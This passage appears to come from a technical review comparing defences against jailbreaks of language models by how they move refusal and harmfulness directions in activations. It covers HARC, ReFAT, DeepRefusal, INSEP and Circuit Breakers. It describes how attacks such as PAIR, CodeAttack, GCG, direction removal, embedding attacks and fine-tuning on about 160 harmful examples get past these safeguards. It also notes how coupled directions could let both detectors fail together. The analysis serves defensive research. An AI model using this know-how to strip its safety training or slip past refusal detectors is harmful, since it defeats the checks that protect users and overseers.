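An activation of a given length would receive the strongest push when it is perpendicular (θ = 90°). A simpler explanation is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts. Adding code-framed requests might therefore help, although Chua and colleagues did not test this.

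It is also uncertain whether the change in geometry causes the change in behaviour. HARC trains the model to write refusals at the same time as it moves the directions, and the paper doesn't test whether undoing the movement brings the jailbreaks back. Only PAIR and CodeAttack appear in both the geometric measurements and the harm scores. Their results fit the intended explanation, since PAIR moved and its harm score fell sharply, while neither happened for CodeAttack.

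The evidence on ReFAT and DeepRefusal concerns behaviour. If a model still refuses after a newly computed refusal direction is removed, it must have learned to refuse by some other route. That doesn't show whether jailbreak prompts now project further towards refusal, which a detector would need. Brugere and colleagues argue that both methods leave harmful and harmless activations separable, so an attacker can always estimate a new direction to remove.

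Their own defence, INSEP, takes the opposite approach and tries to eliminate the separation. It trains the model to lower this quantity, computed from projections onto the refusal direction, while still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones:

separation = (harmful average − harmless average)² / (harmful variance + harmless variance)

INSEP averaged an overall score of 0.799 across the eight models, compared with 0.469 for the undefended models and 0.391 for ReFAT. If the training works as designed, a linear detector that uses this direction would lose much of its signal even though the model refuses more reliably. Good behaviour under attack is therefore not evidence that the directions have held up.

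### How hard the attackers tried

Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues ran GCG against their trained models, and also removed directions newly computed from those models. These attacks were adapted to the new weights, but not to each defence's particular weaknesses. HARC's tests were easier, because Chua and colleagues consider only black-box attackers, who can send prompts but cannot see the model's activations or weights. They took the attack prompts from published collections, so even the prompts from PAIR, an iterative attack, were not refined against HARC. They also included no optimized suffixes. No independent test of HARC appears to have been published.

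HARC's coupling of the harmfulness and refusal directions might help an attacker who knows about it. In the original Llama model, persona prompts suppressed only refusal, so a harmfulness detector could still catch them. If the two directions become nearly parallel, an input that lowers one will tend to lower the other, and both safeguards could fail together. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks need study before strong claims about deployment.

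Results on Circuit Breakers, a baseline in the HARC and DeepRefusal papers, show how much a stronger attack can matter. Derya and Sunar report that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% attack success rate on both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. The attack alters the numbers that represent the input's tokens, so it requires access to the model and doesn't directly apply to HARC's black-box setting.

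Anyone with the weights can also undo HARC by further training. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour, while Circuit Breakers kept part of its effect until about 400. Chua and colleagues attribute this to how little of the model HARC changes, which they also give as the reason it preserves general ability so well.
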